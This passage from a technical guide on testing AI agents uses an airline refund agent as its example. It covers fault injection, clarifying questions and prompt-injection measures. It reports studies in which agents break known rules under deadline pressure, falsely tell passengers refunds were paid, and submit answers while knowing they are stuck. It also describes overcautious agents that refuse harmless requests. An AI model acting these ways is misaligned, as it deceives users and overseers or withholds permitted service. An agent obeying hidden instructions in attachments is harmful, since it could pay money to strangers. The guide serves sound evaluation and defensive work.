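To separate steps from text, Mittal presented the same operations in three ways, using only the three families without tool choice:

| Version | How the operations arrive | Change in log-odds of success per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | One per turn, with the full history | −0.44 |
| Compressed | One per turn, with a carried-over state and only recent turns | −0.69 |
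| Padded | All in a single turn | −0.40 |

These slopes imply that a model that succeeds 90% of the time with two operations would succeed about 61% of the time with 32 operations in the natural version and 36% in the compressed one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps caused the failures, because success declined faster in the compressed version. If long context were the cause, it should have declined more slowly there.

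The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The compressed version also removed the model's own earlier work, as the paper acknowledges, and that loss could explain the steeper decline. In the natural and padded versions, more operations also mean more text. The result is better evidence against cutting off old turns to save money, which Mittal also warns about. A cleaner test of length would keep the operations fixed and add irrelevant text between them.

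Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and describes this as a rising risk of error. But one wrong account balance can make all the later ones wrong, so average accuracy would fall even if the risk of a new mistake stayed constant. To measure that risk, testers should count, at each step, only the runs that were correct up to that point. Some failures occurred because the model produced output that the software couldn't read as a valid action. This happened in 21% of runs, and more often on longer tasks.

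The paper's forecasts for real benchmarks are unreliable. It gives a mean success rate per step (r) of 0.61 and projects 42% success on tasks of eight steps (H = 8), but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The forecasts could be averages of r^H over many models and tasks, some with r close to 1. In that case they don't describe any particular agent.

For the airline, the number of steps a refund requires is part of the task type, while the steps the agent has already taken on other requests in the same conversation count as load.

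### Length or confusable content

Researchers disagree about whether long contexts cause errors because of their length or because they contain material that the model can confuse with the information it needs. Three other recent studies provide evidence, but they all grade answers to questions rather than test agents that take actions.

*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. It tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Average accuracy on math problems was 89.5% when the statements were in order and 55.1% when statements from different problems were mixed together, with the same amount of text. With the number of irrelevant problems fixed, making them more similar to the problem to be solved reduced accuracy in math and especially in analogies. It didn't reduce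 accuracy in questions about chains of events, where the names in the question identified the right chain.

Models also differ in how well they handle long inputs. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models about logs of a simulated agent that had tried to identify a hidden item by guessing and using search tools. The logs range from 32,000 to 4 million tokens, but the paper tests models only up to 2 million. Grok-4.1 still scored above 50% at 2 million tokens, whereas at 1 million Gemini 2.5 Flash had fallen below 40% and GPT-4.1 below 30%.

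With the total length fixed at 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's accuracy still varied greatly. Fang and colleagues explain this by how much text a model has to go through to collect the evidence for one answer:

| Style of log | What the question is about | Text needed (tokens) | GPT-4.1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few turns, long tool outputs | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Many turns, short tool outputs | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
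| Many turns, short tool outputs | Tool outputs | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Few turns, long tool outputs | Tool outputs | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy falls as the amount of necessary text rises, but the questions and the number of turns also change, so four figures aren't enough to identify the cause.

In *MINTEVAL*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted irrelevant sentences among simple facts, taking some from novels and writing others in the same style as the facts. They removed any similar sentence that shared its subject and object with a real fact, so the remaining ones looked like the facts without competing with them. When a model received the whole text, both kinds reduced accuracy by about the same amount. This need not contradict the importance of similarity, because the similar examples in the study by Gupta and colleagues suggested a wrong rule or operation.

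The main MINTEVAL test contains competing facts, because its 15,600 questions are about information that keeps changing, such as an article that editors revise 99 times. The seven systems averaged 27.9%, and the best reached 33.4%. They answered 47.5% of questions about the current state correctly, but only 21.0% of those about an earlier state. Length can't explain this gap, because it also appeared in the part of the test where texts average 300 tokens. There, a Qwen model that received the full text correctly answered 57.4% of questions about the current state and 16.1% of those about an earlier one.

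Results for the longer texts are harder to interpret. The Qwen model could take in at most 65,000 tokens, while texts in the other three parts averaged between 86,000 and 274,000. Some of the model's wrong answers may therefore come from missing text.

These results suggest that length does some harm and competing information does more. The airline can check this for its own agent by testing four versions of each conversation, short and long, each containing either unrelated chat or details of the passenger's other refunds. None of these studies varied the number of tools, but the airline can test that in the same way by adding tools that are either unrelated to the payment tool or easily mistaken for it.

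Harnesses often shorten or summarize long conversations, which can itself cause failures. MINTEVAL examined four retrieval and memory systems and found that the necessary evidence was missing from what they had kept or retrieved in 41.7% of cases. In AgentLongBench, a plain model mostly did better than the same model with a memory system. However, the best system in MINTEVAL scored 33.4%, compared with 21.0% for the model with the full text, perhaps because that system builds its memory around the question. The airline's harness won't know the next question in advance, so the airline should test long conversations with its own shortening method switched on.

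### Scarce memory and busy servers

Limits on computing resources can change an agent's score even if the model and tasks stay the same. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness at six resource levels on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with recommended amounts of memory and processing power. At the strictest level, the system stopped a task's environment as soon as it exceeded the recommendation, while the most generous level had no limit.

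Removing the resource limit raised the success rate by 6 points and cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%. Most of the improvement in success came not from fewer errors but from the agent being able to use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. Increasing resources to three times the recommended level cut errors to 2.1% but barely changed the success rate, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points.

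Testers who drop crashed runs will overstate the success rate if the agent would have failed those tasks anyway. Suppose 50 of 100 runs succeed, 44 fail and 6 crash on such tasks. Dropping the crashed runs raises the success rate from 50% to 53%.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose software-repair tasks need fewer resources. Giving agents five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 tasks, each run ten times. Anthropic recommends being skeptical of leads under 3 points unless both agents had the same resources.

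Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method. Its developers ran the tasks with ample resources, chose limits that didn't affect the results, and gave every task eight hours. They now require new runs whenever someone changes an agent's resources, but if only the grader changes, they just require regrading. A public benchmark has good reason to remove infrastructure load, but an airline should test with the resources its agent will have in use, and then with fewer.

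A busy server can also change what a model writes even when nothing fails. The AI company Thinking Machines, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, explains that servers process requests in batches, whose size depends on how many requests are arriving. A different batch size can change the rounding in the model's calculations, which helps explain why Bjarnason and colleagues got different results at temperature zero.

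Such changes make an agent less consistent, but not necessarily less accurate on average. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day and suspects that slow responses from busy servers are the cause, but it hasn't measured the effect. The airline could measure it by running the same requests at busy and quiet hours.

### Injecting faults

Fault injection means making tools fail on purpose. The airline can put a small program between the agent and each tool that passes most calls through but delays, rejects or alters chosen ones. It should keep a log of every fault, and plan for faults like these:

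| Fault | What the program does | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Brief timeout | Blocks the first payment call, then lets later calls through | One refund |
| Lost confirmation | Lets the payment through but withholds the reply | One refund, after the agent checks whether it went through |
| Rate limit | Rejects calls for a minute and states the waiting time | One refund, after a wait |
| Damaged response | Removes the fare from the booking data | The agent looks up the fare again or asks, without guessing |
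| Permanent outage | Rejects every payment call | The agent reports that it hasn't paid and passes the request to staff |

A fixed plan such as "the first payment call fails" is better for paired comparisons than a random failure rate. With random faults, an agent that makes more calls encounters more faults, so the fault load grows with the length of the task. With a fixed plan, testers can raise the fault load by making the first one, two or four calls fail.

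Testers also have to decide where to inject faults. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, automatic retries kept nearly nine in ten faults from reaching the agent. That setup is right for measuring the agent and its retry software together. To measure how the agent itself responds to errors, testers have to inject faults that the retries can't hide.

Testers should score recovery, false reports of success and rule-breaking separately. They can get recovery from the payment records, false reports by comparing those records with what the agent told the passenger, and rule-breaking from the log of its actions. In this invented example, a brief timeout affects 200 runs:

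| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Correct refund, no rule broken | 154 |
| Correct refund, but the agent skipped the identity check on its second attempt | 6 |
| No refund, and the agent said so | 24 |
| No refund, but the agent said it had paid | 16 |

The agent recovered in 80% of runs, or 77% if only recoveries that followed the rules count. It gave a false report in 8% of all runs, which is 40% of the runs without a refund. If another agent recovered equally often but always reported when it hadn't paid, staff could pick up all 40 unpaid refunds. With the first agent, 16 of those passengers would wait for refunds they wouldn't get.

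Some requests fail even without a fault. To separate those failures from the fault's effect, the airline should also calculate recovery for only the requests that the agent handled correctly in normal conditions.

### Faults that make the task impossible

During a permanent outage, no agent can pay the refund. If a test includes such outages in 10% of runs and counts only paid refunds as successes, the highest possible success rate is 90%. An agent that scores 88% appears to have failed 12% of the time, but it completed almost 98% of the possible refunds.

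Testers can avoid this error by running a reference solution, such as a script that knows the correct steps, under each planned fault. If the script can't finish the task, they need to pass the agent under that fault if it stops, leaves the records in order and tells the truth about what it didn't do. The airline still has to count the unpaid refunds when it forecasts its service to passengers, so it should also publish the system's overall rate.

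The wrong pass rule can also reward misconduct. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a permitted tool and a forbidden one, both supposedly able to finish the task. The permitted tool always returned an error, which agents were told came from a fault in the system behind it, so they could finish only by using the forbidden tool. A test that counted finished tasks would have given the highest score to the agent that broke the rule most often.

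*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) includes similar cases, such as a ban on flying and a deadline that only a flight can meet. It treats a justified refusal as the correct result. These studies deliberately use impossible tasks to see whether agents break rules, so their results don't show how well agents recover from ordinary faults.

### Pressure to finish

Pressure can raise an agent's completion rate by making it more willing to break rules, so testers need to plot violations separately. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in simulated organizations with internal documents, chats and tools. In each of 97 scenarios, the agent could fully complete its task only by breaking a rule, for example by paying an invoice that lacked a required approval. The best permitted outcome was to do part of the work, stop and report.

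The researchers ran every task with and without pressure to finish. Under pressure, the agent's instructions told it to see the task through, and the harness sent it back to work up to six times when it stopped early. They also varied whether the rule was in an internal document or in the user's own request:

| Where the rule was | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
|---|---|---|
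| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

These averages combine very different models. Without pressure, six models broke the documented rules in 50% to 66% of runs and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. Under pressure, the rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

When agents under pressure violated a documented rule, the rule had already appeared on screen in 98.3% of cases. A language model judged 98 of these runs and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. In half of the pairs where only the run under pressure broke a rule, the violation came before the harness had sent any reminder, so the opening instruction was enough to cause it.

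An airline that keeps its refund policy in a separate document could repeat the most important rules in the agent's instructions. The benefit may be smaller than the table suggests, because the version with the rule in the request also specified which items the rule covered. In the other version, the agent had to work that out from the tools.

The percentages apply only when a task and a rule conflict, so the airline needs to know how often that happens before it can estimate violations in live use. The agents also could not ask anyone for approval, so the airline should test its agent with the same option to hand over to staff that it will have once deployed.

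Lee, Hwang and colleagues included tasks in which the action was allowed, to identify agents that were too cautious. Gpt-oss-20b was the least likely to act on these tasks and often used no work tools, so some of its apparent compliance came from not doing the work.

Other studies also find large differences between models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) found violation rates from 0.0% to 62.8% across 12 models in 40 scenarios with performance targets. In PropensityBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the forbidden tool in 79.0% of cases under pressure. The benchmark used six kinds of pressure, including short deadlines and scarce resources, and sent increasingly urgent messages as the permitted tool kept failing. The effect of the messages is therefore hard to separate from that of repeated failure.

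OpenAI's o4-mini chose the forbidden tool more often when its name sounded harmless (59.3% of cases) than when it sounded harmful (15.8%), although the warnings about the tool's consequences were the same. A harmless-sounding name for the airline's tool that overrides fare rules could similarly make an agent more likely to use it.

Testers should change one source of pressure at a time. *EAIR* (2026) studied groups of agents that could pay customers compensation, with a cap of $40 a quarter. Average payments were $62.83 under mild pressure to meet performance targets and $71.96 under strong pressure. But the strong version changed the wording and added both consequences and warnings from a manager, so nobody can tell which of these raised the payments. The agents' combined payments exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 simulated quarters, and in 47 of those every agent stayed within its own limit.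 The airline should therefore check the total its agents pay each passenger as well as each payment.

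## Testing reworded, incomplete and ambiguous requests

A passenger can ask for a refund in a full sentence or in a hurried one full of typos, and may forget to say which booking it concerns. Passengers also contradict themselves, or want their money back for a flight that they wrongly believe the airline has cancelled. The agent should respond differently in each case:

| Kind of request | Example | Correct behavior |
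|---|---|---|
| Reworded | "refund pls, QX7 tmrw" instead of a full sentence | The same refund |
| Missing information | No booking number, and two bookings fit | Ask, or take a safe default and say so |
| Conflicting instructions | "Cancel both tickets", then "my wife is still flying" | Point out the conflict and ask |
| False premise | A refund for a "cancelled" flight that is still scheduled | Correct the mistake and pay nothing |

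An ordinary test compares the final records with an answer key, which can reward an agent for guessing when it should have asked. In an invented example, 80 of 100 requests are clear, and each of the other 20 asks for a refund that could apply to either of two bookings. On those 20, agent A guesses and agent B asks, but the test has nobody to answer B's questions. Both agents succeed on 90% of the clear requests. A also guesses right on half of the unclear ones, so it scores 72 + 10 = 82% while B scores 72%, even though A refunded the wrong booking ten times. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that existing benchmarks give a lucky guess the same score as asking a question that would have settled the matter.

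Requests with false premises cause the opposite error, in which an agent that failed is marked as passing. The records should stay unchanged, and they also stay unchanged if the agent crashes before doing anything. Testers therefore have to check what the agent told the passenger as well as what it did.

### Rewordings that keep the result

Software testers use metamorphic testing when they know how the results for two inputs should be related, even if they don't know what either result should be. For rewording, the two results should be equal. If x is a request, T(x) is the reworded version and f gives the correct final records, then

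f(T(x)) = f(x)

Testers choose a kind of change, such as adding typos, and check that the equation holds for each request. They then run the agent on both versions and compare the final records. The comparison needs no answer key, so the airline can use tickets that nobody has graded. But an agent that makes the same mistake on both versions passes the test, so the airline also needs the correct answers for some of the tickets.

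Rewordings need to be checked for changes in meaning, especially when a language model writes them, as GPT-4o did for Rabanser and colleagues. Suppose a passenger writes "Cancel my Friday flight if I can get the full fare back", and the model shortens this to "cancel friday flight + refund", dropping the condition. An agent that cancels the flight for a partial refund has done what the reworded message asks, but the test counts this as a failure.

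A few rewordings that change the correct result can make an agent look sensitive to wording when it isn't. Suppose 8 of 100 rewordings have this fault, and the agent is marked wrong on all 8 because it does what the new text asks. If it succeeds on 90% of the sound requests however they are worded, its measured success rate on reworded requests is 0.92 × 90% = 82.8%. The airline would see a drop of about 7 points caused entirely by the faulty rewordings.

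*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found faults at a similar rate when a language model deleted details from workplace tasks. Of 233 shortened tasks, it classified 18 (8%) as new tasks that an agent could complete as written. For example, deleting the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a valid request for all users. Deletion is more likely than rewording to change a task, so the rate for careful rewordings should be lower.

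To catch these faults, the airline can first use software to flag any date, number, name or word such as "unless" that appears in only one version of the request. It can then have two employees read only the reworded request and each write down the correct final records. The airline keeps the rewording if both answers match the correct records for the original request.

As with a change of harness, the airline should rerun the original requests unchanged. If outcomes differ on 12 of 100 requests after rewording and on 9 of 100 in the rerun, the wording may account for only 3 of the changes.

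### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark of 544 easy prompts, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). One prompt asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

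The main measure, family pass^4, credits a model only if it answers correctly across the related prompts and across repeated runs. Family pass@4 instead credits a model that succeeds at least once. The five best of the 18 models scored as follows:

| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Single answers correct (pass@1) | 96% to 98% |
| Family pass@4 | 100% |
| Family pass^4 | 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8% |

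Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

Much of the gap for the best models would exist even if they handled every version equally well. A model with a 97% chance of answering any prompt correctly gets four in a row right only 88.5% of the time. That alone produces a gap of 11.5 points, compared with the measured average of 14.2. To isolate the effect of the different versions, testers would have to compare four runs of the same prompt with one run of each of the four versions.

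Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text and symbols. An airline whose passengers send photographs of receipts or boarding passes should give those requests their own cells.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, in May or June 2026, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. The prompts in a family are closely related but need not share the same correct answer. The researchers tested single answers, without tools or a harness, to measure the model alone. An airline therefore can't use the scores to determine whether its agent would pay the same refund if the request were reworded.

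### Scoring questions and actions separately

To test an agent on requests with missing information, testers first need to define what counts as asking the user a question. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts any explicit request to the user for information, approval or permission that the task needs, even if no answer follows. It doesn't count stopping, or doubts that appear only in the agent's private reasoning.

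*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which tests research agents, also separates agents that state an assumption and go ahead from those that show no sign of noticing the gap in the request. For the airline, a stated assumption is fine for a seat preference that the passenger can change later, but not for a payment. The airline should list which defaults are safe before it runs the test.

In an invented example, 30 of 100 requests need a question. The agent asks in 24 of those, and also in 14 of the 70 that need none:

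| Situation | Requests | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a question, agent asks | 24 | 20 |
| Needs a question, agent guesses | 6 | 2 |
| Needs no question, agent asks anyway | 14 | 13 |
| Needs no question, agent acts | 56 | 52 |

Recall is the share of necessary questions that the agent asks, here 24 of 30 (80%). Precision is the share of its questions that were necessary, here 24 of 38 (63%). The agent succeeds in 20 of the 24 cases (83%) where it receives an answer to a necessary question. It succeeds on 87% of all requests, but on only 73% of those that needed a question.

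Whether an agent asks too many questions depends on how much questions and errors cost. Suppose each question costs the airline $1 in delay and annoyance, and each wrong result costs $30. An agent that never asked, but matched the tested agent on clear requests and guessed right on a third of the unclear ones, would get 75 requests right. Asking therefore prevents 12 errors, which saves $360, and the questions cost $38.

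In general, a question is worth asking if

(s_a − s_g) L > c

where s_a is the success rate after an answer, s_g is the success rate from guessing, L is the cost of an error and c is the cost of a question. For an unclear request, the left side is (83% − 33%) × $30 = $15. The airline should therefore worry more about the six missed questions than the 14 unnecessary ones, which cost $14 in total.

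Precision also depends on the task mix. If only 5% of live requests needed a question, the same agent would ask 40 necessary and 190 unnecessary questions per 1,000 requests, and its precision would fall to 17%. The airline should report both recall and the share of clear requests on which the agent asks (here 20%), because neither changes with the mix.

Trinh and colleagues combine precision P and recall R into one score, called Ask-F1:

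2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. That makes it hard to get a good score by asking about everything. But the formula sets the trade-off between missed and unnecessary questions regardless of their costs, so it's a poor guide for an airline whose errors cost 30 times as much as its questions.

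A test needs complete requests as well as unclear ones, because an agent that always asks would get a perfect score on unclear requests alone. *CLEAT* (2026), which introduces a way to train agents to ask, found that methods with similar asking rates on vague instructions could differ substantially in how well they distinguished vague instructions from complete ones. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs each scenario with a variant in which the agent should act. The airline could similarly write a second version of each unclear request with the missing detail restored.

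### What agents do when information is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. Agents received either the full or the shortened report and could question a simulated user who had the full one. When the instructions merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none for 44% of the shortened reports and asked unnecessary ones for 8% of the full reports. When the instructions described asking as critical to success, these rates fell to 18% and 3%.

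Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the three sets of instructions. Its accuracy at identifying which reports needed one was still 50%, because half of them did not. Its recall was zero, which makes the failure clear.

When agents had to ask clarifying questions, they recovered much of the performance they had lost on shortened reports. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on these reports reached 89% of its rate on full ones. It usually explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. It averaged four questions per report, compared with Qwen's six, and learned nearly as much as Qwen did.

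Pu and colleagues removed one or two details from tasks in three benchmarks, producing 285 incomplete tasks. They ran each one with and without a tool for asking a simulated user. The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed at least once in three attempts, for the 100 tasks based on MCP-Atlas, Scale's tool-use benchmark:

| Model | Complete request | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Runs with a question |
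|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The first column overstates the drop. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that the top three models had completed at least once, so those models start at 100% by design. Some of their successes were probably lucky, so the models would score lower if they were given the complete requests again.

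GPT-5.2 asked a question in nearly every run, including many in which it didn't need to. On 20 of the 100 tasks, agents could reliably infer what was missing. At least 17% of GPT-5.2's runs with a question were on these tasks. This minimum assumes that all its runs without a question were also on them.

The type of missing detail matters too. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 92% of the tasks missing background context, but only 37% of those missing a constraint such as a threshold or a time limit. For the airline, a missing refund limit may therefore do more harm than a missing explanation of the passenger's trip. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase like "the file" could be worse than deleting it, because agents then often confidently made a wrong assumption.

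The researchers also varied how costly a question seemed, by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user. The gains are in partial credit, compared with runs in which it couldn't ask:

| What the agent learned about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid an error | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Sitting there, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

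The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3. An airline can adjust how often its agent asks questions by changing one sentence in the instructions, and it should test several versions to find where the gain is too small to justify more questions.

On the software-repair tasks, Gemini 3 Flash's partial-credit score rose by 7 points when it had a tool for asking questions, even though it asked none. Gains of that size in this study could be differences between runs.

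HiL-Bench is harder because each of its 300 tasks has three to five gaps, and the agent can't complete the task without resolving all of them. Half the tasks are database queries and half are software repairs. These are the results for the queries, again with three attempts per task:

| Model | Full information | Must ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
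| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

On software repairs, no model completed more than 10% of the tasks when it had to ask, and none had a recall above 37%.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models lack judgment about when to ask. But the number of gaps per task also explains a lot of the failures. An average task has 3.8 gaps. If Claude Opus 4.6 found each one independently with a probability of 61%, it would find them all in about 15% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts about 40% of the time, which is close to its actual score. The same calculation gives only 1% for GPT-5.4, so its successes must be concentrated in certain tasks. Most refund requests probably lack at most one detail, so an agent with the same recall should do much better on them.

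Agents can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by rewarding questions that addressed a real gap and penalizing irrelevant or repeated ones. Precision and recall improved on held-out tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software repairs, and vice versa, although each test used only 30 tasks.

Newer models still ask too few questions in some settings. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users with different habits. On information tasks, where users left out the most requirements, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Across all tasks, the models asked 609 questions, of which only 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about requirements the user had already stated.

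### Conflicts and false premises

In HiL-Bench, 22% of the gaps are contradictions. One request is for statistics about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California. The agent passes only if it notices the contradiction and gets an answer that resolves it.

Before testers label a request as conflicting, they should check whether an existing rule already settles it. If a passenger demands a refund that the airline's policy forbids, the policy applies and the agent doesn't need to ask. If a passenger writes "sorry, I meant Saturday", the later message replaces the earlier one. But if a passenger asks to cancel both tickets and also mentions that his wife is still flying, he has to choose. The agent should mention both statements in its question, because a yes to "Shall I go ahead?" wouldn't show which one he meant.

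Agents don't always report the problems they notice. A language model sorted HiL-Bench's failed runs by cause, and one category, alignment failures, included runs in which the agent misjudged its own progress. In 45% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures in this category, the agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Testers should credit an agent for noticing a problem only if it tells the user.

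There is less evidence on how agents handle false premises. Kelly and colleagues list false-premise questions among five areas where people had posted elementary AI mistakes online, but their benchmark tests only single answers. The airline can build its own test by keeping the passenger's message the same and changing the database. In one version, the airline has cancelled the flight and the agent should pay. In the other, the flight is still scheduled and the agent should say so. An agent that pays in both versions is accepting the passenger's claim without checking it, and one that refuses in both isn't using the database either.

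### Simulated users

Most of these studies use a language model to play the user, and its behavior affects the results. In HiL-Bench, this model compares each question the agent asks with a list of registered gaps. It gives a prepared answer if the question matches a gap and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". This makes results repeatable, but real users don't usually tell an agent which of its questions matter.

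Vijayvargiya and colleagues simulate a user who answers only from the full bug report and says when it doesn't contain the information, although this user can also tell the agent which files to change. They acknowledge that the simulated user may be more cooperative than real users. Their shortened reports also differ from naturally incomplete ones, which contain more error messages, code and half-finished sentences.

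A simulated user with more freedom can introduce errors. In PersonaCUABench, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Cases with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, and the others scored 0.29. For the same task, asking a question was associated with a higher score for four models and a lower score for five, so poor answers may have hidden the benefit of good questions.

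*AM-Bench* estimates the result of asking without a simulated user. Each run's outcome becomes

(1 − C) Y + C F

where Y is the observed outcome, C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, and F is the average outcome of three runs with the complete request, using the same model and harness. This is cheap, but it assumes that any question gets a full answer and that the agent uses it. In HiL-Bench, between 44% and 74% of the models' questions were irrelevant. An estimate that gives them full credit is better understood as an upper limit.

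The airline's ticket archive contains real exchanges in which staff questioned passengers, including some where the passenger gave a wrong booking number or never answered. The airline can use these to set how often its simulated passenger gives a wrong answer or none. When a question goes unanswered, the correct outcome is for the agent to move no money and pass the request to staff.

### Deciding which requests need a question

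Whether a request is incomplete depends on what the agent can find out for itself. If a passenger has only one booking and the agent can look up accounts, the passenger does not need to give a booking number. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, distinguishes between details that agents can infer from the user's history and details that only the user knows. By default, the best agent asked for just 44.3% of the details that only the user knew.

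Pu and colleagues label a missing detail according to how agents perform without it. They call the gap outcome-critical if every trial fails and the agents don't all end up with the same result, and benign if every trial succeeds. This avoids relying on someone's opinion about the text, but the labels depend on the agents in the trials. A stronger agent might infer a detail that earlier ones couldn't, so asking about it would no longer be necessary.

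Human labels don't change with the agent, but they do depend on who assigns them. Suppose a second employee reviews the 14 unnecessary questions in the invented example and decides that five were reasonable. Recall rises only from 80% to 83%, but precision rises from 63% to 76%, though the agent hasn't changed. The airline should have two people label each request, using the same tools as the agent, and report the agent's scores with and without the requests they disagree on.

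In live use, requests arrive unlabeled. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text of their database tasks but no access to the databases, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Most gaps became apparent only once the agent started looking in the databases. The airline's harness therefore has to look up the passenger's bookings before it assigns the request to a cell.

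## Testing with adversarial input

Attacks on an airline's agent become more frequent when they work, whereas typos and missing booking numbers arrive at about the same rate however well the agent handles them. Someone who discovers that an attachment with the right hidden instructions gets a refund paid to a stranger will send more such attachments and may tell others. Attackers also choose the type of request, the timing and the wording, so they can target the conditions in the profile where the agent is least reliable, and they can try again after every failure.

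The average success rate over a fixed list of attacks doesn't estimate the risk from an attacker who can choose among them. Suppose a tester runs 200 known attacks, of which 198 never work and two always do. The attack success rate is 1%, but anyone who knows either of the two working attacks can succeed every time. In the weighted sum R = Σ w_c r_c, the passengers' needs determine the weights for ordinary requests, but the attacker chooses the weights for attacks and can do so after learning something about the success rates.

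The main threat to an agent like the airline's is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. A passenger might, for example, forward a hotel invoice without knowing that it contains such instructions. These attacks are possible because a language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, with no formal way to tell them apart.

### Three measures

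Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, set the pattern for most later tests. They built simulated versions of an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank, and wrote 97 ordinary tasks for them. Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals gave 629 security cases. The researchers used three measures:

- Success without attack is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
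- Success under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.
- Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

In this invented example, an airline runs 100 refund requests through three agents, once with a harmless attachment and once with an attack in it:

| Agent | Success without attack | Success under attack | Attack success rate |
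|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every request | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops at anything suspicious | 82% | 15% | 1% |
| Ignores the hidden text and carries on | 92% | 88% | 3% |

The agent that refuses everything has the lowest attack success rate but completes no requests. The cautious agent turns away passengers whose attachments are harmless, and anyone can block a refund by planting suspicious text. If one request in 1,000 carries an attack, then per 1,000 requests the cautious agent fails about 100 more than the third agent and prevents 0.02 more successful attacks. The airline should prefer the cautious agent only if a successful attack does more than about 5,000 times as much harm as a failed request.

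An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that, among 2024 models, the more capable ones were easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried.

Their tests of defenses show why the list has to include success without attack. A separate program that scanned tool results for injections raised so many false alarms that the agent became much less useful. Another defense made the agent choose its tools before it read any outside text, which cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. It worked mainly where the user's task only involved reading and the attack required writing. In 17% of cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. A refund agent has this problem because it needs the payment tool to do its job.

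Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo checks the final records with a program, because text that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge. The airline should also log whether the agent opened the attachment. If 2% of all attacks succeed but the agent opened only 40% of the attachments, then 5% of the attacks it opened succeeded.

### Repeated attempts

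An attacker needs only one success, so the risk is measured by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability a, pass@k is 1 − (1 − a)^k. With a = 2%, the attacker's chance of success is 18% after 10 attempts and 87% after 100.

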